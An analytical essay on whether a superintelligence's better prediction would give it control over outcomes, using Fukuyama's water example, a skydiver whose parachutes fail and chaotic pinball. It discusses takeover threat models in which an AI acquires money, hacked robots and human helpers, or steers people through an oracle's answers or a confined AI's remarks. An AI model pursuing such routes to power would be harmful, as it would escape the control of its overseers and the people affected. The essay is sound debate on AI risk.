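# Does superhuman prediction give control over outcomes? The gap between foreseeing and acting in debates about AI risk

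## The two arguments and the terms they use

Debates about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are often about how much a system with superhuman mental ability could do. Some writers expect that a machine far better than people at thinking would also achieve its goals, even if people resisted. Critics answer that foreseeing events and changing them are separate abilities, so a machine could foresee a great deal without being able to change much.

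An engineer at a leading AI firm suggested in a talk that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poorer countries. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama objects that competing interests hold these cities back, not ignorance of what a good water system looks like. Residents do not want to pay higher charges, unionised water workers fear for their jobs, business owners do not want the streets torn up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama writes that a superintelligent machine might understand all of this and have no way of overcoming it. The two sides disagree in this case about whether a machine with a much deeper understanding of the problem would be as stuck as the officials who face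 it now.

### Terms

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that is much better than the best humans at almost every mental task but still obeys physical law. *The Power of Intelligence*, an online essay on the limits of such systems, uses a stronger version, with arbitrarily high cognitive ability or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, because any limit on that version also applies to everything weaker. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) uses "superhuman" for systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Several of her doubts about the risk argument depend on this smaller margin.

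A passive forecast describes what will happen if the forecaster does nothing about it, for example that a district will have no safe water next summer. A conditional forecast describes what would happen if someone took a given action, for example that if the city raises charges by a fifth and spends the money on pipes, the district will have safe water in three years and the mayor will lose the next election.

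Skill at passive forecasts does not guarantee skill at conditional ones. Suppose a system learns from years of records that taps usually run dry the day after water tankers appear in a street. A forecaster should use the tankers as a sign that the taps will run dry. But if the city banned tankers because of this pattern, the taps would still run dry, and residents would have no tankers to supply them. Observers can eventually check every passive forecast against what happens, as long as the forecaster does not intervene, but they can check a conditional forecast only if somebody takes the action in question.

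Control means reliably bringing about a chosen outcome from a range of starting conditions. It is narrower than power, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define as "the ability to modify one's environment" in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A camper whose fire spreads into a dry forest modifies the environment greatly with almost no control over the outcome. Grace counts vagueness about "control" among the gaps in the usual risk argument, and adds that the argument seems to assume control is zero-sum when it is not.

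An agent's means of action are the things it can use to change the world, such as a valve, a budget, a machine or a person who does as it asks. Feedback is measuring the result of an action and using it to correct the next one. For example, a waterworks operator can keep the pressure steady by watching a gauge and adjusting a valve, without knowing in advance how much water the city will use.

### The sceptical argument

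Different critics supply different parts of the sceptical argument. Assembled, it runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence's surest advantage over people is that it predicts better.
2. Bringing about an outcome takes more than a forecast. It also takes an action that would produce the outcome, the means to perform that action, and enough time for it to work.
3. Prediction does not supply the action, the means or the time.
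4. So superhuman prediction does not imply superhuman control.

People often picture superintelligence as a forecaster. The columnist Ross Douthat, for instance, imagines a machine that could foresee a plot against a dictator, including the month and the conspirators. Some sceptics accept that AI could forecast this well, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

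The critics mostly agree on what it takes to bring about an outcome. Reason's book review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* lists feedback, memory, actuators (the parts that let a machine move things) and persistent goals. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee stresses resources and time. He notes that the physicists of the Manhattan Project and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park helped the Allies win the Second World War, but governments had to mobilise vast resources before anyone could use their insights, and none of the scientists he names ended up with significant political power. Lee adds that smarter people think of better experiments but still have to wait for the results, which regularly surprise them.

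The argument is valid, but it shows only that prediction does not imply control. A superintelligence might still have control, because it might get the action, the means and the time from some other source. The premise that prediction does not supply an action is also ambiguous. It is plainly true of passive forecasts, since "the district will have no safe water" does not indicate what to do. A good set of conditional forecasts, however, identifies the effective action, if one exists. A sceptic who grants superhuman skill at conditional forecasting has therefore conceded that prediction can supply the action, and must base the case on means and time.

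### The reply

Defenders of the risk argument can set out their answer in the same form.

1. The risk argument concerns agents that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. It does not concern systems that only answer questions.
2. Such an agent uses conditional forecasts to rank the actions open to it, so better forecasts lead to better choices.
3. It can observe the results and correct its course, so it does not need one forecast that holds from start to finish.
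4. Some of the actions open to it would give it further means, such as money, machines or human help.
5. So a far more capable agent would usually bring about more of what it aims at than a less capable one, wherever its situation leaves it some room to act.

*In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* defines an oracle AI as one that only answers questions, and an agent AI as one that might also send emails or control actuators. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes his proposal for a "Scientist AI", a predictor with no stake in how things turn out. Wiblin compares it to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. The sceptical argument applies very well to such a system. But the article *Oracle AI* points out that an oracle can still act in one way, through its answers. If a city council carries out whatever the oracle recommends,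 those answers can determine how the council uses its budget and staff.

How much an agent gains from ranking actions depends on how much their chances of success differ. Let G be the goal, safe water within five years, and let P(G | a) be the probability of reaching it if the city takes action a. Suppose the true values are 2 per cent if the city does nothing, 10 per cent if it raises charges at once, and 45 per cent if it first settles with the unions and breaks up the water gangs. A passive forecast gives only the first figure. An agent that knows all three can raise the chance of success from 2 to 45 per cent with means the city already had. If all three values were 2 per cent, even perfect knowledge of them would not improve the city's chances.

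In general, an agent's best chance of achieving G is the largest value of P(G | a) over the set A of actions it can perform. Better conditional forecasts help it find the action with that value. They do not by themselves add actions to A or raise the values of those already there, which depend on what the agent owns, who cooperates with it and how much time remains. The sceptics argue that A is too limited. The reply succeeds only if A already contains an effective action that people have overlooked, or if the agent can enlarge A as it acts.

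The premise about correcting course matters because being able to correct course reduces the need for foresight. A commenter on the essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* says that the better one can control outcomes, the less one needs accurate long-range forecasts.

The case for enlarging A is that resources are useful for almost any purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents of the risk argument, make it in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give the example of people, who evolved on the surface of the earth with no particular drive to go underground but dug enormous pit mines because they wanted things made of metal. Another page, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, says that software could get hold of physical resources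 through robots that companies hand over or that an AI hacks, and through people who act on its behalf.

These channels exist, but using them takes resources, and how much it takes depends on the agent's starting position. Grace observes that money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness help an agent gain power, just as intelligence does, and that AI systems may lack all four. She knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence always outweighs an advantage in the others. People also disagree about how long AI would need humans to run its factories and mines. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never come.

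### Intelligence as prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it, where steering means choosing actions that lead to a chosen outcome. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they compare the word "intelligence" to "engine". A rocket motor and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both count as engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. In the same way, anything that predicts and steers counts as intelligent, however it works inside.

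Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two kinds of work because there is a common standard for judging predictions but none for choosing goals. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the sky is blue, and is paid in proportion to the probability it gave to the right answer. Claiming 100 per cent for blue earns 0.8 on average. The honest answer earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the last term), so the scheme rewards exaggeration. Paying by the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive. With natural logarithms, the honest answer scores −0.50 on average and a claim of 90 per cent scores −0.54, while a claim of 100 per cent risks a score of minus infinity. Logarithms also add up, so the total score is the same whether the forecaster is asked about the sky and the wetness of the ground in one question or in two. Because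 every forecaster is scored against the same facts, Yudkowsky and Soares expect minds with the same information to converge on the same predictions as they improve.

This holds best for forecasts of what the forecaster will later observe, which is the kind they discuss. Forecasts of what would happen if someone took a particular action are never scored if nobody takes it. An agent needs such forecasts to steer, so an excellent record at passive prediction is weaker evidence of skill at steering than it may seem.

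Goals do not converge. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and want opposite things. Yudkowsky and Soares support the point with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, if an agent's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, then it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical scale of how good each outcome is for it. Evidence can correct the agent's beliefs, but its utility function can be anything. The theorem applies whether the agent has a million options or two, so an agent could meet every condition and still have little power to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

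Reason's reviewer argues that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their premise by counting steering as part of intelligence, which merges understanding with acting. Any sufficiently intelligent system is then by definition an agent that shapes the world, and a claim about how some AI systems might behave becomes a tautology about all of them. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict commute times without being able to clear the traffic.

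The examples are sound, and Yudkowsky and Soares could accept both. They cite the stock market as an example of prediction and the chess program Stockfish as an example of steering, each within a narrow domain. They also write that "words are just words" and allow other people to define intelligence differently.

Without the word, the risk argument needs the claim that developers will build systems that both forecast well and choose actions well across many kinds of task. This claim is not a tautology, because it could turn out to be false. The examples of the economist and Google Maps do not count against it, since nobody doubts that prediction can exist without steering. They show only that a developer who wants steering has to add it.

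Developers are adding steering to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself according to how well it succeeds at a task, so its outputs are no longer pure predictions. ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word, but it will often steer to a different punchline because earlier training discouraged swearing. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* also dates the move beyond pure next-word prediction to ChatGPT. Reason gives an out-of-date account when it describes these models as "prediction without steering" and says that when companies build agents on top of them, the parts that set goals and plan rely on traditional, interpretable techniques.

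It is less certain how far developers will go in making systems goal-directed. Grace agrees that such systems are commercially attractive, because their owners don't have to decide what to do at each stage. But she describes a wide range between a thermostat and an agent that takes every opportunity to further its goal. A household robot could tidy reliably by following many fixed rules, without ever searching for new ways to get a tidy house. If more strongly goal-directed systems are hard to use without causing damage, buyers have a reason to choose weaker ones.

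Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a developer could stay safe by building only a predictor. To predict the physical world well, a system sometimes has to design experiments and change its plan partway through, for instance when it finds that the apparatus needs stronger magnets, and that is steering. Reason answers that a weather model able to run experiments would be more accurate than one that could not, but still would not control the weather. This is right about control, because being able to plan an experiment on clouds does not give a system control over them. But it does not answer the objection about design, that the search for the best predictor may produce a system that plans.

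Reason's complaint is about a real mistake, and people who haven't read the book make it too. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that power comes more from authority and trust than from scheming. A reader replied that intelligence can contribute strongly to power even if the most powerful people are not the cleverest. That is true, but it leaves open how large the effect is.

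"Steering" is ambiguous in the same way. If it means choosing well among the available actions, the risk argument still has to show that a system that chooses well will find or gather enough means. If it means getting what one wants, the definition already assumes the system has the means, and Reason's charge stands. Narayanan and Kapoor also place the dispute between capability and power. In their causal chain, rising capability leads to power, and power to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising. On their reading, people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about keeping power from very capable systems, so they try to make the systems' aims safe instead. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on keeping power from the systems rather than on making their aims safe.

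### What nobody can foresee and what nobody can change

Sceptics often fail to separate the claim that nobody can foresee certain events, however clever they are, from the claim that nobody can change certain events, however well they foresee them. Fukuyama's water example illustrates the second claim, because he grants the machine its understanding. Lee moves from foresight to control in one sentence when he writes that wars, elections and cultural change are beyond the predictive power, "and hence the control", of even the smartest humans. *The Power of Intelligence* makes the same move more cautiously about chaotic systems, in which small errors about the present grow until detailed forecasts fail. It argues that intelligence becomes much less useful without better predictions to plan on.

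Neither claim follows from the other. Astronomers can predict the time of an eclipse centuries ahead but can't change it. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without a forecast of who will open a window. Unpredictability weakens control when an agent must commit before it gets the decisive information, or when a correction would come too late or take too many resources. It may hardly matter when the agent can keep measuring and adjusting with few resources.

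The distinction also affects the sceptical argument, which grants that a superintelligence predicts better than humans. Where nobody can foresee events, a superintelligence lacks that advantage, and the sceptic is relying on a limit to prediction rather than on the gap between foreseeing and acting.

The example of a skydiver with a failed parachute tests almost only the claim about unchangeable events, since one can suppose the skydiver has perfect foresight and ask what they could still do. Pinball tests the claim about unforeseeable events, because the player has working flippers throughout. The weather tests both claims, because forecasts fail after a limited time and people have little ability to move storms. In financial markets, one can give a trader tomorrow's news and see how much money they make from it. Elections and wars involve limits on both prediction and action, as well as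 other people who react. Handicap chess and Go test the claim about unchangeable events by degrees, because the stronger player starts from a worse position and the size of the handicap measures how far skill can make up for it. A bid for power over humanity involves both claims, and the agent making it could also try to gain new means of acting along the way.

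## A falling skydiver: perfect foresight with few options left

Suppose a skydiver's main parachute fails to open, and then the reserve fails too. The skydiver can predict how fast they will fall, where they will hit the ground and almost exactly when, but nothing they can do with their arms and legs would make the landing survivable. A sceptic about AI risk can argue from this case that a superintelligence might also foresee an outcome in full and have no way to change it.

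The skydiver example does not come from a critic, but critics do make the general claim it illustrates. Heninger, in *superintelligence is not omniscience*, writes that even unbounded cognitive ability does not imply unbounded skill in dealing with the world. Heninger argues mostly from chaos, which makes the forecast itself unreliable, whereas the skydiver's forecast is perfect. The skydiver also has most of what Reason's reviewer thinks steering needs beyond prediction: feedback from an altimeter and a view of the ground, a memory, and a persistent goal, but no actuators.

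### How long the fall takes

A skydiver falling face down soon reaches a steady speed of about 120 miles per hour, or 54 metres per second. In Scientific American's *How a Skydiver Jumped without a Parachute--on Purpose--and Lived*, Nancy Koreen of the United States Parachute Association says that spreading the limbs slows the fall by perhaps 10 miles per hour. The skydiver would still be falling at more than 100 miles per hour.

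Skydiving students can estimate their height by counting seconds. USPA's *Category C*, a page of its training manual, allows ten seconds for the first 1,000 feet and 5.5 seconds for each 1,000 feet after that. By this rule, a fall from 4,000 metres (about 13,100 feet) to the ground takes about 77 seconds. A normal jump from nearly the same height has only about 60 seconds of freefall, according to USPA's *Discipline-Specific Recommendations*, because the parachute opens with some height to spare. After 60 seconds, the skydiver has fallen about 10,100 feet. If the main parachute then fails to open, the skydiver is about 17 seconds from the ground.

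Skydivers therefore choose in advance the height by which they will act in an emergency. USPA's *Recommendations for Everyone* sets this at no lower than 2,500 feet for students and holders of the most basic licence, and 2,000 feet for holders of the next two licences. At full speed, a skydiver would fall from these heights to the ground in about 14 and 11 seconds. Someone who can't find or pull the main handle should try at most twice, or for at most five more seconds (about 900 feet of freefall), before turning to the reserve.

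According to the same page, a skydiver below 1,000 feet should not release a faulty main parachute, but should open the reserve and land with both. A reserve can therefore still save someone below that height. The height at which it stops helping depends on how fast it opens. The small parachute that pulls it out can hang for several seconds in the disturbed air behind a falling body. If the reserve took three seconds to open, a skydiver at full speed would need about 160 metres. At 50 metres, that skydiver would hit the ground in less than a second, too soon for a packed reserve to help.

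### The reachable set

An agent's reachable set, R(s), contains every outcome it could still bring about from its present situation s, with the means and time it has. With perfect foresight, the agent would know every outcome in R(s) and a plan that leads to each, but this knowledge would not add any outcomes to the set.

Suppose a skydiver's parachute has opened properly in still air and glides 2.5 metres forward for every metre it descends. If we ignore the height lost in turns, a skydiver at height h can land anywhere within a horizontal distance of 2.5h. This gives a disc with an area of π(2.5h)², or about 19.6h², so halving the height leaves a quarter of the area.

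| Height | Radius of the disc | Area of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 2,500 m | 19.6 km² |
| 500 m | 1,250 m | 4.9 km² |
| 100 m | 250 m | 0.20 km² |
| 50 m | 125 m | 0.05 km² |

A steady wind shifts the disc downwind without changing its size.

Parachutist's *When, Not If* describes a training exercise in which a jumper practises an emergency on the ground. The jumper pretends to open the reserve, then hears that they are at 1,500 feet and a mile from the drop zone, where they had meant to land. They have to say what they would do next. At a glide ratio of 2.5 to 1, they can cover 3,750 feet in still air, but the drop zone is 5,280 feet away. It went out of reach at about 2,100 feet. A jumper who noticed the problem at 2,500 feet could have glided back, but at 1,500 feet they have to find another field. USPA advises jumpers to choose an alternative landing area by 2,000 feet.

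Without outside help, an agent's reachable set can shrink but never grow. Any landing a skydiver can still make from 500 metres was also possible from 1,000 metres, as the end of a longer plan. The set also includes outcomes that depend on means the agent can acquire by its own efforts. If a skydiver on the ground can borrow a working parachute, the landings it makes possible are already in the set. A list of what an agent owns today can therefore understate what it could achieve. The risk argument depends on this point because it includes the claim that an AI could gather money, machines and human help.

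### What a forecast of failure is worth

The value of information is the expected result of choosing after learning something, minus the best expected result of choosing without learning it. Let u be how good the result is, a the action and y the answer the agent receives:

V = E[max over a of E(u | a, y)] − max over a of E(u | a)

The first term is an average over the possible answers, with the agent picking the best action for each. In the second term, the agent has to pick one action for all of them. If the same action is best whatever the answer, the two terms are equal and the information has no value. A free forecast can't have negative value for a lone skydiver, who can ignore it.

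Some invented figures show how the value of a forecast changes during a jump. A skydiver is going to jump today and cares only about surviving. The main parachute fails once in 1,000 jumps, and the forecast reveals whether it will fail on this one. A skydiver surprised by the failure survives by using the reserve 99 times in 100. One who knows in advance can open the reserve early, and survives 999 times in 1,000.

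Before boarding, a skydiver without the forecast has a 1/1,000 × 1/100 chance of dying, or 10 in a million. With the forecast, they can swap a faulty set of parachutes for a borrowed set with the usual failure rates, and the risk falls almost to zero. The forecast therefore raises their chance of survival by only about 10 in a million, because failures are rare and the reserve usually works.

At 4,000 metres, just after leaving the aircraft, the skydiver can't swap parachutes but can choose which one to open first. Without the forecast, the best choice is the main. Opening the reserve first would leave no back-up, so the risk would be 1,000 in a million, even with the reserve's higher success rate when opened first. With the forecast, the skydiver opens the reserve first only when the main is going to fail, and the risk is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The forecast lowers the risk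 by 9 in a million, nearly as much as it would on the ground.

At 50 metres, with both parachutes still packed, the chance of survival is practically zero whatever the skydiver does. The forecast is worth zero.

If neither the skydiver's own set nor the borrowed one has a reserve, a forecast before boarding reduces the risk from 1,000 in a million to about 1 in a million, so it is worth about a hundred times as much as it was with a reserve. A forecast just after the exit is worth nothing, even though the skydiver has more than a minute left. Having fewer options can therefore make early foresight more valuable and late foresight useless.

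### A forecaster who learns earlier

A defender of the risk argument can reply that the skydiver is helpless only because the sceptic assumes he gains foresight after jumping. A skydiver who could foresee the parachute failure would have known about it on the ground, and would have changed parachutes or stayed there.

How well this reply works depends on what causes the failure. USPA traces most malfunctions to equipment failure, careless packing, or a poor or unstable body position while the parachute opens. A good enough inspector might find a packing fault before take-off. Body position can't be inspected that early, but the skydiver controls it, so a warning could still help them correct it. The better forecaster would learn of the failure as late as everyone else only if nobody could detect its cause before the jump.

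A commenter on Heninger's essay objects more broadly that intelligence is about acting to make the outcomes one wants more likely, not about "being a brain in a vat and predicting things." Another commenter would ask an oracle for plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. A reserve parachute fits such a plan because it works without anyone knowing which jump will need it. Skydivers have no special foresight, but they carry a reserve on every jump, and USPA advises them to keep their options open. An agent that planned as well as it predicted would presumably take similar precautions.

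A skydiver can even prepare to land without a parachute if he knows early enough that he won't have one. On 30 July 2016 Luke Aikins, a professional skydiver, jumped from 25,000 feet (7,600 metres) without a parachute or wingsuit. He landed in a 100-by-100-foot net in Simi Valley, California, and climbed out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Without a parachute, sky diver plummets into net from 25,000 feet* (2016).

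The fall took two minutes. Scientific American reports that Aikins received GPS alerts in his helmet, and that lights on the net turned red when he was off course and white when he was on it. He kept the aircraft's forward speed as he left it, so he could not drop from directly above the net. On the way down, he corrected his course by drawing his arms back along his body, which made him glide forward. Just before reaching the net, he rolled onto his back so that his body would fold the way the spine bends.

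The net spread the stop over a longer distance. A body that stops from speed v over a distance d has an average deceleration of v²/2d. At 54 metres per second, stopping within half a metre means about 300 times the acceleration of gravity. Stopping over 15 metres in a net reduces that to about 10 times. Without the net, no steering in the air could have reduced the deceleration this much.

Aikins and the doomed skydiver fall at about the same speed, and neither has a parachute, but Aikins knew long in advance that he wouldn't have one. Guinness World Records' *Highest skydive without a parachute* puts his preparation at a year and a half, and PBS's *Skydiver sets world record for highest jump without a parachute* (2016) refers to "years of preparation". He could plan around having no parachute because he had time to arrange a net and rehearse hitting it. The same knowledge would have been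 useless if he had first learned it at 50 metres.

The sceptic can answer that knowledge did not make the net. Aikins also depended on other people's permission. According to Outside's *Luke Aikins’ 25,000-Foot, Record-Setting Freefall*, the Screen Actors Guild, a Hollywood union, threatened about 25 hours before the jump to make him wear a parachute, and dropped the demand only shortly before he jumped. Fukuyama's water example has the same obstacle. One success also doesn't establish control, because control has to be reliable. In Scientific American's article, Michael Turoff, co-author of a skydiving handbook, calls the jump a "ridiculously dangerous stunt" that could easily have ended in a death.

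### The late moment and the missing means

A skydiver whose parachutes have failed is a counterexample to the claim that better foresight always gives more control. But the argument that foresight gives AI an advantage applies only to agents with some options, and the falling skydiver has almost none.

To use the example against the risk argument, a sceptic has to show that a superintelligence would also learn what it needed too late to act, or would lack the means to act even earlier. The example assumes that the skydiver has neither time nor means, but the two sides disagree about whether a superintelligence would have them. The officials in Fukuyama's city have years before the next water crisis and already control a budget. They may still fail, but the skydiver example doesn't show that they will. The sceptic would need evidence about the unions, the water gangs and the voters. The defender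 of the risk argument also can't assume that an AI would have a year and a half and a helpful crew just because Aikins had time to prepare.

It can also be hard to tell from outside how many outcomes an agent can reach. The blog Astral Codex Ten (2025) describes how the more speculative writers on superintelligence answer people who doubt that it could do things that look physically impossible. They argue that a chimp might feel safe from humans in a tree because it could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters, and that people might be just as wrong about what a superintelligence can't do. An onlooker who saw Aikins leave the aircraft and didn't know about the net would likewise have underestimated his options.

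The chimp example shows that a less capable observer can overlook a way out, but not that one always exists. Sometimes physics leaves very little room for one. At 50 metres above the ground, the skydiver has less than a second left and can hardly slow down. Eighteen months earlier, with money and helpers, the skydiver would have far more plans to consider, and an observer who says that none of them could work is much more likely to have missed one that would.

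## Pinball: unpredictable motion and repeated correction

In pinball, a player uses flippers at the bottom of a sloping board to keep a steel ball from dropping out of play. Unlike the falling skydiver, the player can act throughout the game, but nobody can predict the ball's path for long.

In an essay for AI Impacts, a group that studies how advanced AI might develop, Heninger (2023) calculated how long a forecast of a pinball's path can stay accurate. He concluded that even a superintelligence would soon reach a limit, both in predicting the ball and in playing the game.

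### Twelve bounces

Heninger simplifies the pinball machine to a flat, frictionless board with three discs at the corners of a triangle. The ball moves at constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a disc. The player launches the ball and wants it to bounce among the discs for as long as possible, because it can't drop out of play while it is there.

Suppose two balls approach a disc of radius R on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disc is round, they hit its surface at angles that differ by at least d/R radians. Each ball bounces off at the same angle it came in, which doubles the difference, so the two paths spread apart at an angle of at least 2d/R. Once the balls have travelled a distance L to the next disc, they are at least 2Ld/R apart.

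Heninger takes R as 2 centimetres and L as 5 centimetres, so 2L/R is 5. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so after N bounces it is at least 5ᴺ times its original size. Since 5¹² is about 2.4 × 10⁸, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than a disc's radius, so one ball could hit a disc in the centre while the other missed it.

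Launching the ball even more precisely would not help. At the scale of atoms, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain, so the motion becomes unpredictable again after a similar number of bounces. Heninger infers that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, however good its simulation or launcher.

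Motion is chaotic when small errors grow exponentially like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this property sensitive dependence, and the weather also has it. In a chaotic system, better measurement adds little foresight. A player who can aim to within 0.1 millimetres can no longer predict the ball's path by the fourth bounce. Aiming to within the width of an atom, which is a million times more precise, extends the forecast only to about the twelfth bounce.

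*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) makes the same point with a simple equation that repeatedly squares the last value and subtracts 1.9. If the values are positions in metres and each step takes a second, a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres ruins the forecast after 49 seconds. A starting error a million times smaller extends the forecast to 74 seconds. Even if the error were only the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, below which no measurement is possible, the forecast would last only about three times as long as the original 49 seconds.

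### From a limit on prediction to a limit on skill

Heninger concedes that a superintelligence might predict better than people after eight bounces if it designed sharper cameras or more precisely machined boards, but it would soon reach the same limit. He argues that skill is also limited, because a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently.

The pinball essay is part of a wider investigation by Heninger and his co-author Aysja Johnson into whether there is "ample headroom" above humans. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best possible. It can be small because people already do the task almost perfectly, or because the task is so hard that no person or machine could do it well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives noughts and crosses as an example of the first kind and planning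 a pinball shot several bounces ahead as an example of the second. Chess lies between them, because machines play it far better than people do.

Heninger and Johnson claim that intelligence brings diminishing returns in dealing with chaotic systems. In many simple chaotic systems, one can still predict how often each kind of event will happen, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. But it could not recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

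The argument works well against one kind of story about AI. AI Impacts describes a confined AI that makes a remark to someone, which slightly changes the tone in which that person speaks to the next person they meet and leads, through a long chain of events, to factories that build weapons for the AI. Nobody could plan this, because the chain depends on an early act that the AI never gets to correct. AI Impacts adds that few people base their worries on such a story.

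*Limits of the Technological Singularity* draws the much stronger conclusion that superintelligent machines may be little or no more capable than people. It bases this on the view that prediction and planning are the main purpose of thought. The conclusion would follow only if an agent had to foresee the whole course of events before acting.

Heninger's simplified board builds in that requirement because it has no flippers, so the player acts only once, at the launch. The 12 bounces measure how long the effect of that single action remains predictable, not how well someone could play if they could act again.

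### Branwen's reply

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied that Heninger had proved something about an idealised board with no player and then drawn a conclusion about players. He asked what would change if the calculation had given 120 bounces instead of 12. If the conclusion about skill would stay the same, the argument doesn't depend on the number.

The main evidence comes from Heninger's own essay, which raises the objection that pinball is not purely a game of chance, since some people become much better at it than others. Heninger explains that professional players catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it carefully at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They try to keep it away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. Heninger thinks this supports his view because the players avoid what they can't predict, while Branwen thinks it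 refutes that view because they still score highly.

Catching the ball works because it removes errors that have built up. A ball can arrive at a raised flipper along many slightly different paths and still come to rest in the same place, so the player can then aim from a known position.

Players who can predict only one shot ahead can still differ greatly in how much they score. Suppose, with invented figures, that one player completes a shot and catches the returning ball 99 times in 100, and another does so 999 times in 1,000. On average, the first makes 99 successful shots before losing control and the second makes 999, so the second scores about ten times as much. Chaos still hurts both players, because a missed catch may send the ball among the discs, where its path depends on luck, but this happens less often to the player with steadier hands.

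Branwen claims more broadly that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can make up for one another. A controller that reacts very quickly can manage with poor forecasts and weak interventions. His example is a tokamak, a machine that uses a magnetic field to hold a plasma, which is a very hot gas of charged particles. The plasma is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds by itself. Fairly simple control systems hold it in place because they are fast, and researchers are trying to improve them with neural networks that predict better.

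He also points out that a player who badly wanted a high score could change the machine. They could steer the ball with a magnet, block the gap between the flippers, open the back and switch on the operator's settings, or pay a professional to play. Chaos theory doesn't rule out any of these actions, but Heninger left them out of the set A. Each requires something the player may not have, such as a magnet, a key or money, so this part of the reply depends on the player's means.

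Branwen goes too far in claiming that a system that is extremely sensitive at some points must be extremely insensitive at others. This is false on Heninger's board, where every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. It is closer to the truth for a real pinball machine, whose flippers can bring the ball to rest.

### The mathematics of correction

Now suppose that a player could nudge the ball at every bounce, for instance by shifting a disc slightly. Let x(k) be the distance between the ball's actual path and the intended one at bounce k, and let u(k) be the effect of the nudge by the next bounce:

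x(k+1) = 5x(k) + u(k)

The player measures x(k) and gets a reading y(k), which is wrong by at most e. The player then applies the nudge u(k) = −5y(k), which leaves a deviation of only five times the measurement error, so the ball is at most 5e from the intended path at the next bounce.

With an initial error and a measurement error of 0.1 millimetres, the largest possible distances from the path are as follows.

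| Bounce | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.1 mm | 0.1 mm |
| 1 | 0.5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 2 | 2.5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 3 | 12.5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 4 | 62.5 mm | 0.5 mm |

Without correction, the error passes the 2-centimetre radius of a disc by the fourth bounce, but with correction it stays within half a millimetre at both the fourth bounce and the thousandth. The player only needs to predict what a given nudge will do over the next bounce, not where the ball will be 12 bounces later.

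The same equation shows how speed, precision and strength can substitute for one another. Suppose the player can nudge the ball by at most 4 millimetres. The player then can't recover from an error of more than 1 millimetre, because it would grow by more than 4 millimetres before the next bounce. A player who corrects every time keeps the error within 0.5 millimetres, but after one missed correction it can reach 2.5 millimetres, which is too large to recover from.

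A sensor five times as precise would keep the error within 0.1 millimetres. Missing one correction would then let it grow to as much as 0.5 millimetres, which the player could still correct. A nudge five times as strong would help as much, because it could correct errors of up to 5 millimetres instead of 1. With either improvement, the player could miss one correction, but not two in a row.

Prediction becomes more important when the controller is slow. If each reading arrives one bounce late, the player has to work out the present error from an old measurement, and the guaranteed distance rises from 5e to 25e. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) presents a method for systems that move too fast for ordinary correction. The method calculates each correction one or more cycles before it is due, which leaves time to measure the system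 and apply the correction.

### How much the player has to measure

Engineers have also worked out how much information a controller needs. Suppose the player knows only that the ball is somewhere in an interval, and each bounce makes that interval five times as wide. A sensor that can report only four values divides the widened interval into four parts, each 5/4 as wide as the original, so the player's uncertainty keeps growing however well they choose their nudges. With eight values, each part is only 5/8 as wide as the original, and the uncertainty shrinks until small new disturbances offset the reduction.

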